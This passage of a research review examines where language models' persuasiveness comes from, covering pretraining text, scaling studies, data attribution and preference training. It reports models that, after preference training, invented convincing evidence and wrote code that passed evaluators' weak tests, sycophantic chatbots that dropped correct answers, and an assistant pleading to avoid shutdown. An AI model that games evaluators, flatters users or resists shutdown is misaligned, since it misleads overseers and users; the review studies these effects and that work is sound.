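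Three language models picked the successful reply 57% to 65% of the time when they directly judged which was more persuasive. Hoang and colleagues then had the models rate each reply on eight features from psychological experiments, such as how interesting and how truthful it seemed. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 83% when a separate statistical model used these ratings, along with a score for expected belief change based on earlier experiments.

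The improvement may come from training on known outcomes rather than from psychological research. The statistical model had trained on 3,456 posts with known outcomes, while the language models had no examples. That training might have helped just as much with features unrelated to psychology. A simple model trained on word counts from the same posts reached only 56.5%, so the psychological features do seem to carry useful information. But language models supplied the ratings, so they could already recognize those features when asked about them.

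### Predicting experiments that a model has not read

A model that needed trial reports to know what persuades people should do badly at predicting trials whose reports it has never seen. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments. They described a hypothetical American to the model, showed it the message from one version of an experiment, and asked how that person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for many imaginary people and compared the average answers between versions to get a predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

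The researchers later expanded the analysis to 469 effects and 119,330 participants in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. Its predictions remained strongly correlated with the results for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered the answers. Openly available models also did well.

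GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. The *Nature* paper also covers 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The experts chose badly among the booster messages, so matching experts may not be a high standard for predicting behavior.

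These results are evidence against the idea that a model can predict whether a message works only if its training data discussed that message. They are weaker evidence against the research hypothesis as a whole. Even if an experiment on loss framing was unpublished, GPT-4's training data probably included many earlier papers on the technique. GPT-4 might have learned to predict people's reactions from those papers, from ordinary conversations and arguments, or from both.

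Other tests have had mixed results:

- *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models to forecast results from study registrations and analysis plans, without internet access. The forecasts were generally very accurate, although some plans may have been revised after their authors had seen results.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments. Predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model may have seen some of the results.
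- *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a case where the effect depends on something else, such as who is reading, and tailoring a message relies on knowing about these.
- *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model ranks several messages, the ranking contains less information than it seems to, and researchers can find out how much less only by comparing it with human data.

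A model can also be good at imitating people but bad at predicting what would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared language models with simple statistical methods. The two had similar errors in predicting individual answers (24 to 26 percentage points for the language models and 23 to 24 for the statistical methods), but different errors in predicting treatment effects. When the researchers chose prompts that made the simulated answers more realistic, the predicted effects became less accurate. General text gives a model a lot of practice at sounding like people, but this finding suggests that such practice doesn't automatically teach it how a message will affect them, so experimental records could still add something.

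Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found more direct evidence that training on experimental data can help a model predict how people respond. They fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion parameters on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of its training, the model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before fine-tuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

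The experiments therefore contained information that the original model either lacked or wasn't using. But the model was trained on individual people's answers, which papers rarely print in full. It was also tested on how well it predicted people's answers, which a model could do well without being any better at changing them. The study supports the idea that experimental data are useful, but it doesn't show that reading health-communication papers makes a chatbot more persuasive.

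Better predictions could still help a persuader. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but identify which existing ones would do the most damage.

### How much text there is

Health-communication papers are a tiny part of a normal training corpus. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, for example, covers 1,149 studies, not all of them about health. If each study had its own paper of 8,000 tokens, the papers would total about 9 million tokens. That is 0.00006% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models.

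The whole field is larger, and its size depends on what counts as health communication. A trial of reminder letters might count, or it might be classed as research on running a clinic. Suppose a generous definition included 20,000 papers (an assumed figure, not a count). At the same length, they would contain 160 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the corpus. Even ten times as many papers would make up about 0.01%. The share would be much larger in a corpus made only of science.

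Health-communication papers could have a large influence on a model despite being a small share of its training text. A model can learn something from the few documents that cover it, and results from vaccination trials tend to appear in few places. Developers may also include high-quality scientific papers several times while using only part of the web text they collect, so the papers could make up more of the training than their length suggests.

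The count also leaves out what other people have written about the research. Someone who reads that a "claim your dose" message worked may repeat the finding in a news story, a lecture, a marketing guide or a health agency's advice to clinics. Counting papers therefore understates the research's influence, and these retellings would stay in the corpus even if a developer removed every paper.

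## Persuasion learned from web text, fiction and advertising

Most persuasive writing, such as a mattress advertisement, a sermon on forgiveness or an online argument about parking, is about something other than persuasion. According to the general-text hypothesis, a language model learns to persuade by predicting text like this. Early models could write persuasively before developers began training them on human approval, so the ability doesn't require preference training. Showing that it doesn't require persuasion research either is harder, because these models' training data probably included some.

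### How predicting text teaches rhetoric

Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. For one document, the loss is:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the document's tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first. If the model assigns the true next token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, that token adds 0.7 to the loss instead of 2.3.

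Although this formula has no term for persuasion, a model can lower its loss by learning how persuasive text works. Suppose an advertisement opens with the question "Do you wake up with back pain?" The next sentence will probably describe the pain further or introduce a mattress, and a guarantee and a reason to buy today will follow. A model that has learned this order will predict the advertisement better than one that has learned only grammar. It can learn the order from thousands of advertisements, even if no document states that the problem should be described before the product.

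Other kinds of text require the model to keep track of a listener. Someone replying in a debate usually picks out a weak point in the previous post, so a model that can find it will predict the reply better. In a novel, a daughter who wants her father to sell the family house will argue differently if earlier chapters show that he is afraid of falling on the stairs than if they show that he is short of money. To predict her words, the model has to connect them to what he cares about.

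A model trained to predict text learns what persuaders write, which is not always what works. General text does contain some clues about what works. People on debate forums sometimes say that a reply changed their mind, and companies probably reuse the advertisements that sell, so those appear more often. But these clues are less reliable than a controlled trial, and in fiction the author decides whether a character is persuaded.

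### How much persuasive text a corpus contains

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each kind of page a typical web corpus contains. They took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. A large model labeled a sample of pages by topic and format, and a small model trained on those labels sorted the rest. Where the large model was confident, the small model's format labels matched it 91.8% of the time.

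Developers usually filter such a corpus again for quality, so Wettig and colleagues also calculated the mix that two popular filters would leave. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with high educational value, and DCLM-fastText keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows some of the 24 formats.

| Kind of page | Web corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fastText |
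|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Press releases and other organizational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

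Product pages, organizational news and spam together make up 17.1% of the web corpus, about six times the share of all academic writing. In a 15-trillion-token corpus with the same mix, product pages alone would contain about 10,000 times as many tokens as the health-communication literature, even using a generous estimate of that literature's size.

The filters change this balance considerably. FineWeb-Edu removes much of the advertising and more than triples the share of academic writing, which then exceeds the three promotional categories combined. DCLM-fastText also removes most of the product pages, but it raises the share of fiction and increases the share of forum arguments by half. A developer who wanted less persuasive text might see the drop in advertising and overlook the increase in arguments.

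These shares are only a rough guide to how much persuasive text a model is trained on, because some product pages only list dimensions and a news article may quote a politician's entire appeal for votes. Web crawls also miss most published novels, which developers sometimes add from other collections.

### Two early models without preference training

The best direct evidence that a base model can persuade comes from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment, run in December 2021 with 8,221 US adults, used GPT-3 davinci. OpenAI gave that name to the original 2020 version, which had no supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and sold its instruction-following versions under other names.

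A base model only continues text, so the experimenters prompted GPT-3 with examples of propaganda. They started with six short articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia probably backed. For each one, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the topic. Participants read an original article or one of GPT-3's and said whether they agreed with its main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

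| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as the propagandists, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers either edited the prompts or discarded the two failures. When they edited the prompts and also took the best article on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7%. That figure probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because they chose the best articles using the same survey results.

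The increase of 19.1 percentage points can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects of more recent chatbots, because it counts the people who agreed, while most of the later experiments measured the average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. Many participants had also probably never thought about the claims before, and it is easier to convince someone that Saudi Arabia made a promise than to change their view of immigration.

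The experiment shows that a model can write persuasively without preference training, but not that GPT-3 learned this from general text alone, since its corpus probably contained some persuasion research and the prompt contained three examples of propaganda. But copying the style of an article about one subject doesn't supply arguments about another, so much of GPT-3's ability must have come from its training.

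Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, used an even earlier OpenAI model, a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It had no preference training either. To generate messages about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent some birth defects, they fine-tuned the model for about an hour on 11,311 tweets with the hashtag #folicacid. The model then wrote 1,000 new tweets.

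The tweets were upbeat and often told readers to do something immediately, which health researchers call a "cue to action". Some also encouraged readers to feel capable of acting. The model had learned these features from its two sets of training text, as Schmälzle and Wilcox had not built any theory of persuasion into the system.

Persuasion research may still have had an indirect influence, because some of the tweets mentioned public health agencies, whose campaign writers may know that research well. Human approval may also have had an indirect influence. OpenAI built GPT-2's original corpus from web pages that had done well in Reddit votes, and Schmälzle and Wilcox think this may explain the lively tone.

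Their study measured the quality of tweets, not their persuasiveness. An editor chose 30 usable tweets from a random sample of 60 that the model wrote, and 129 students rated them slightly above 30 random human tweets (3.57 against 3.30 on a five-point scale). The editor's help mattered because the model also produced advice to take four pounds of folic acid a day.

### What followed

Researchers soon tested chatbots that had been through preference training. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared GPT-4o's articles and conversations with professional human articles on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In spoken conversations, GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of a human partner. In later text experiments, newer chatbots were much more persuasive than human experts.

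Prompting also became easier. For *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 for propaganda, giving them only an instruction and the claim to argue for, whereas GPT-3 had needed three sample articles. In *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin (2024) used prompts to produce text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their medication.

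Propagandists also began using such tools. *Generative propaganda* reports that a state-backed website published more articles on a wider range of subjects after adopting AI.

These studies are more relevant to present-day chatbots but less useful for finding out where persuasion comes from, because a finished chatbot reflects pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training together. The old experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3 have another advantage. Developers trained both models before the web filled up with chatbot-written text, so, unlike a base model from 2026, they could not have picked up the effects of preference training from it.

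### Larger models and longer messages of the same kind

Another approach is to compare many base models given the same fine-tuning, so that any difference in persuasiveness should come mainly from pretraining. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* with 22 open models of 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and added two commercial models for comparison. Each model wrote 30 messages of about 200 words on US political issues. The experiment had 25,982 participants, some of whom read a human-written message or no message.

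A message from a model of average size changed attitudes by 5.77 pp. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank quickly relative to the increase in size:

expected attitude change = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Doubling the number of parameters adds about 0.9 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, whether the model starts with 1 billion or 50 billion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded people about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

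To find the reason, the researchers scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models with an average of 2 or less had no estimated effect on attitudes. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a statistically significant association with persuasiveness. Message length, moral language and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness either.

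If that explanation is right, the larger models had an advantage mainly because they wrote coherently and did what the prompt asked. A model could learn these general language skills from almost any large collection of text, even one with no persuasion studies. But the evidence for the explanation is only a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues advise readers to treat the explanation with caution. Larger models may also have learned other things that help them persuade. The study appeared in a journal the next year as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025).

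A pilot for the same study compared four versions of Llama 2 7B that were fine-tuned in different ways. Three were copies of the base model, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from a different public collection. The fourth was Meta's own chat version, which had also had preference training. The pilot had 2,325 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the four. Meta's much more elaborate training may have added little to the persuasiveness of short written messages, though a pilot of this size could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

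Conversations demand more than short messages, because the chatbot has to answer objections over several turns. In the preprint of their later UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by the amount of computation used in pretraining, which is roughly:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Among the chat-tuned models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp of attitude change (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25 pp). The largest of these models, with 405 billion parameters, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, with half a billion, so the predicted difference between them is about 6.8 pp. Among models fine-tuned by their developers, the estimate was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase (interval −1.18 to 1.85 pp). Differences in fine-tuning may therefore have hidden the effect of pretraining.

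These results show that better pretraining makes a chatbot more persuasive, at least when the fine-tuning stays the same, but not which documents are responsible. The biggest models had more parameters and were trained on more text, up to 15 trillion tokens. They also made more accurate claims, so some of their advantage may come from greater factual knowledge. Large models are better at recalling facts that appear only a few times in their training text, such as the result of a vaccination trial, so the trend is also compatible with the hypothesis that models learn to persuade from scientific literature.

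### The chat-tuning examples came from ChatGPT

The chat-tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, but their 100,000 example conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset generated with ChatGPT, so they may not be a clean test of persuasion without preference training. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another replied, producing about 1.5 million conversations.

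Ding and colleagues mention that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences. Chat-tuned models that imitate its answers can therefore indirectly acquire habits that human raters rewarded, such as confident explanations and orderly lists of reasons, without a reward model of their own.

The 2024 study has the same problem. Its models learned from GPT-4 Alpaca, a collection of GPT-4's answers. The other two collections in the pilot also relied on answers from OpenAI's chatbots, so the pilot compared direct preference training with imitation of models that had already received such training. This makes the lack of a difference much less surprising.

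Every chat-tuned model saw the same UltraChat examples, so the examples cannot by themselves explain why larger models were more persuasive. Larger models might imitate ChatGPT more successfully, though, which would account for part of the trend. The fact that ChatGPT wrote the examples matters more for the overall level of persuasion. If a chat-tuned model changes attitudes by 6 percentage points, nobody can tell how much of that change it would have produced if people had written the examples. Databricks employees wrote 15,000 examples in 2023 for a model called Dolly, but no published experiment appears to have used them to compare persuasiveness.

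The GPT-3 experiment is better evidence that models can learn to persuade without preference training, while the scaling experiments are better evidence that pretraining matters for persuasion in conversation.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Data attribution could in principle show which documents a persuasive answer draws on. The obvious method is to delete a document, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

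influence of document d on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here θ is all the model's parameters, f is the quantity to explain (usually the log probability of a particular answer), and L(d, θ) is the model's loss on document d. The gradient, ∇, lists how much a quantity changes when each parameter increases slightly. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.

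The formula estimates how the answer's probability would change if document d counted for slightly more in training. The last two terms estimate how the parameters would move, and the first term converts that movement into a change in probability. For a model with one parameter and the invented values ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L = −3, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5, so the document makes the answer more likely. In a corpus of N documents, deleting this one would lower f by about 1.5 ÷ N.

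A real model has billions of parameters, so H has billions of rows and columns, and researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many training passages. In small models, the most influential passages often only shared words with the answer, while in large models they were more likely to share its theme.

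In one of their examples, which comes close to persuasion, an AI assistant was told that a user might shut it down. It asked the user to consider its perspective and said it would like to keep existing. For the largest model, the influential passages included fiction about machines with humanlike feelings and a wish to survive. This is only one answer, and nobody measured whether it would persuade anyone, but it suggests that a model can draw on stories when it makes a plea.

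Ruis and colleagues compared how language models draw on pretraining data for facts and for skills in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but rarely the answers to simple mathematical problems. On the mathematical problems, the models relied less on any single document, and the influential ones tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code.

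Persuasion probably involves both facts and skills. A model might depend on a few documents for the fact that "claim your dose" did well in a vaccination trial, but it could learn how to answer an objection, which is more like a skill, from millions of arguments. If so, removing the health-communication papers from its training data would remove its knowledge of some trial results but leave the skill almost intact.

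The comparison with mathematics also supports the opposite view. The documents that helped with reasoning often explained a procedure. A paper on how to counsel a reluctant patient does too, so it could have more influence than its length suggests. The comparison is limited, however, because a page can state in full a correct method for solving a mathematical problem but not for persuading someone.

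OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's full training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. It could show that a chatbot had copied a slogan from a trial report, but it doesn't estimate how much a passage influenced the output, and it would miss a technique that the model expressed in its own words.

No published study appears to have applied data attribution to persuasion. An ordinary attribution study would explain why a chatbot wrote a certain reply, whereas the question here is why the reply worked. Researchers could start with pairs of replies whose effects on people they had already measured, and define f as the difference between the two log probabilities:

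f = log p(more persuasive reply) − log p(less persuasive reply)

They could then add up the influence of product pages, fiction, forum arguments and health-communication papers separately. The totals would still only estimate the effects of small changes, so they would not reliably predict the effect of removing a whole source, especially one that overlaps with another.

### Models that have read only science

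A model trained only on science would be a more direct test, and some exist. Meta released Galactica in November 2022, with up to 120 billion parameters. Its corpus of 106 billion tokens was mostly scientific papers, with some textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, when users showed that it could produce confidently worded nonsense in the form of a scientific article.

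BioMedLM, from Stanford University and the company MosaicML, is smaller, with 2.7 billion parameters. It learned only from abstracts and papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Its developers report that after fine-tuning it could give useful answers to patients' medical questions.

No one appears to have published measurements of how persuasive either model is. Galactica's failures suggest that a model can learn to sound authoritative from papers alone, but people noticed its mistakes, and sounding authoritative is only part of persuading someone. Measuring these models would not settle the question, because PubMed covers health-communication journals and both models were probably trained on the papers that the proposal would remove. To settle it, researchers would have to train a second copy without those papers.

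Removing the papers from such a corpus could be expected to have a larger effect, for two reasons. First, they would make up a larger share of it. In a corpus the size of Galactica's, the same generous guess at the size of the literature comes to about 0.15% of the tokens, roughly 140 times its share of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Second, the corpus would contain less persuasive text from other sources. Most scientific papers address other experts, whereas a health-communication paper may quote a leaflet for new parents or a counselor's conversation with a smoker. Such quotations add very little to the similar text on the open web, but in a corpus of chemistry and genetics they might be among the few examples of someone trying to change a stranger's habits.

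Some medical papers quote interviews with patients, and psychology papers describe what people believe and want. Ordinary scientific papers are also persuasive writing, and a supervisor with scientific training might find their style more convincing than a leaflet's.

### Models that have read only old text

The opposite test keeps the general text and leaves out modern research. Experiments on persuasion became common only in the middle of the twentieth century. Janis and Feshbach published their well-known study of fear appeals in dental hygiene lectures in 1953. The training data for a model limited to text from before then would include sermons, election speeches, Victorian novels and advertisements for miracle tonics, but hardly any controlled trials of messages.

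Researchers have begun to build language models trained only on historical text to study history. Ranke-4B, a family of models from a project at the University of Zurich, includes one whose training text stops at 1913. TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobby project, uses texts from nineteenth-century London. No published study appears to have measured whether either can persuade people.

If a model trained only on text up to 1913 could persuade modern readers about as well as a similar model trained on modern text, that would be strong evidence for the general-text hypothesis. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might know nothing about modern vaccines or housing, or might sound odd. Experimenters could reduce these problems by choosing a timeless topic and giving both models the same facts. The old text would still contain some theory of persuasion, because people have been writing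 manuals of rhetoric since Aristotle, though these manuals give advice without trial results.

### How chat tuning could bring rhetoric back

The developer of a science-only model would probably fine-tune it on conversations so that researchers could talk to it, and ready-made collections such as UltraChat are a cheap way to do this. UltraChat conversations average 1,467 tokens, so 100,000 of them contain about 147 million tokens, nearly as much text as a generous estimate of the entire health-communication literature. A developer could remove all of those papers and then add a similar amount of text written by ChatGPT, which was itself trained on web text and human approval.

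Nobody knows how much rhetoric a science-only model would learn from such fine-tuning. In the 2024 pilot, 10,000 examples were enough to make Llama 2 about as persuasive as Meta's chat version, and GPT-2 learned the style of a health campaign in an hour. But both models had already been trained on a lot of general text, so the fine-tuning may have mostly brought out abilities they already had. A model trained without any arguments between ordinary people might need far more examples, or it might learn to copy ChatGPT's style without being able to answer a real objection.

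The developer could instead ask scientists to write the conversations and cover only technical questions. This would keep out most of the salesmanship but not all persuasion, because a scientist who answers a colleague's question also guesses what the colleague doubts and chooses the evidence most likely to resolve that doubt.

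## How preference training rewards convincing answers

Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers that seem better to raters. If raters can't easily check which answer is right, the chatbot can earn reward by being convincing, even if its training text contained nothing about persuasion and its developer only wanted it to be helpful.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a question with two answers, A and B, and picks one. From many thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

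P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so an answer's score rises the same way whether they chose it because it was right or because it sounded confident.

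Suppose two answers are equally correct, but raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Raters' preference for confident answers can outweigh their preference for correct ones. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an equally confident wrong one 70% of the time (a log-odds gap of 0.847), and a confident answer over an equally correct but hesitant one 80% of the time (a gap of 1.386). If the two effects simply add up, a confident wrong answer has a log-odds advantage of 0.539 over a hesitant correct one, and raters choose it 63% of the time.

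### From a score to a new chatbot

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the way it wrote before. The training tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability before preference training. KL measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The ideal solution is:

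π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.405 multiplies the confident answer's odds by exp(4.05), or about 58. If the chatbot used to give the confident version 10% of the time, it would now give it 86% of the time, even though raters preferred it in only 60% of comparisons. The raters may also have disagreed with each other, with 60% of them always preferring confidence and 40% always disliking it, but everyone would still get the confident chatbot.

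Real training falls well short of this solution, because developers stop early and the chatbot tries out only a small sample of possible answers. But the formula is useful for thinking about how data filtering and preference training interact. Suppose that filtering the corpus makes a persuasive style ten times rarer, so that the chatbot starts out using it in 1% of answers instead of 10%. With β = 0.1 and invented preferences, the ideal results are:

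| Share of answers in this style before preference training | Share afterwards if raters choose it 60% of the time | Share afterwards if raters choose it 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 99.8% |

Filtering still makes a large difference if raters only slightly prefer the style, but preference training almost completely undoes it if they strongly prefer the style. Preference training can't bring back a style so rare that it never appears in the sampled answers, because it can only reward what the chatbot writes. Removing health-communication papers alone is unlikely to make a persuasive style that rare in a model trained on ordinary web text.

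### Approval, agreement and attitude change

Convincing a rater that an answer is good, pleasing a user, and changing someone's attitude on an issue are three different things. A rater who checks an answer about an unfamiliar article usually has no prior opinion to change. A user who is told they were right keeps the same opinion, perhaps more firmly. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot had to move people towards an assigned position, which many of them opposed at the start.

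Ordinary preference training rewards answers that make a good impression and please users. It doesn't measure how anyone's attitude changes over a conversation, although a developer can train on that change directly. Whether ordinary preference training makes chatbots better at changing attitudes therefore depends on how much that skill overlaps with the skills it rewards.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

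*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on persuading raters. It tested whether ordinary preference training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would make a model more convincing when it was wrong, without anyone intending it.

In a reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, a model trained mostly on computer code, wrote solutions to difficult problems. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the experimenters could compare what evaluators believed with the truth.

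The experimenters put the reading model through preference training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's careful judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Because they had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, they imitated how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple inputs on each program, so the experimenters rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests from a larger set.

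Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Increase in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after |
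|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Before the training, the reading model already made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its logical mistakes also became harder to spot. After training, the programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the evaluators' tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an easier-to-read program from the original model passed 58.3% but failed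 the first test an evaluator tried.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The cause seems to be rewarding something that only resembled correctness, rather than reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

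The programming result is directly relevant to the proposal to filter out persuasion research. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on little text about human psychology compared with an ordinary chatbot, and its reward came from two tests that resembled what people check, with no human opinions included. It still learned to get bad work past its evaluators. This narrow skill would not help anyone win an argument about immigration, but it is close to the danger Kumar and Garrabrant described, where designs only look good to their inspectors.

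However, these were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had little time. A team that spent a week testing an important program would catch many of these errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Many also abandoned correct answers when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

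To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. From these descriptions, a statistical model predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most useful predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

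Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, and the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Pretraining is a plausible source because people often agree with each other politely in general text.

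The same researchers used 266 common misconceptions to separate the effect of convincingness from that of agreement. The reward model scored a well-written defense of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the defense, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defense higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the misconceptions, so any preference for a false answer came from finding it convincing, not from seeing their own views repeated.

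Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. If the model starts by agreeing with the user in a share p of its answers, the first small step of training changes that share in proportion to:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it doesn't)

So agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers score higher on average, even if the best single answer is a correction. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found different results for different kinds of sycophancy, since agreeing answers can have a higher average score on one set of questions and a lower one on another. Shapira and colleagues report that higher average scores for agreeing answers were common in their computational experiments. They also derive a penalty for agreement that would stop sycophancy from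 increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible.

How strongly raters favor agreement is less clear than early research suggested. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to grade how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved that validation.

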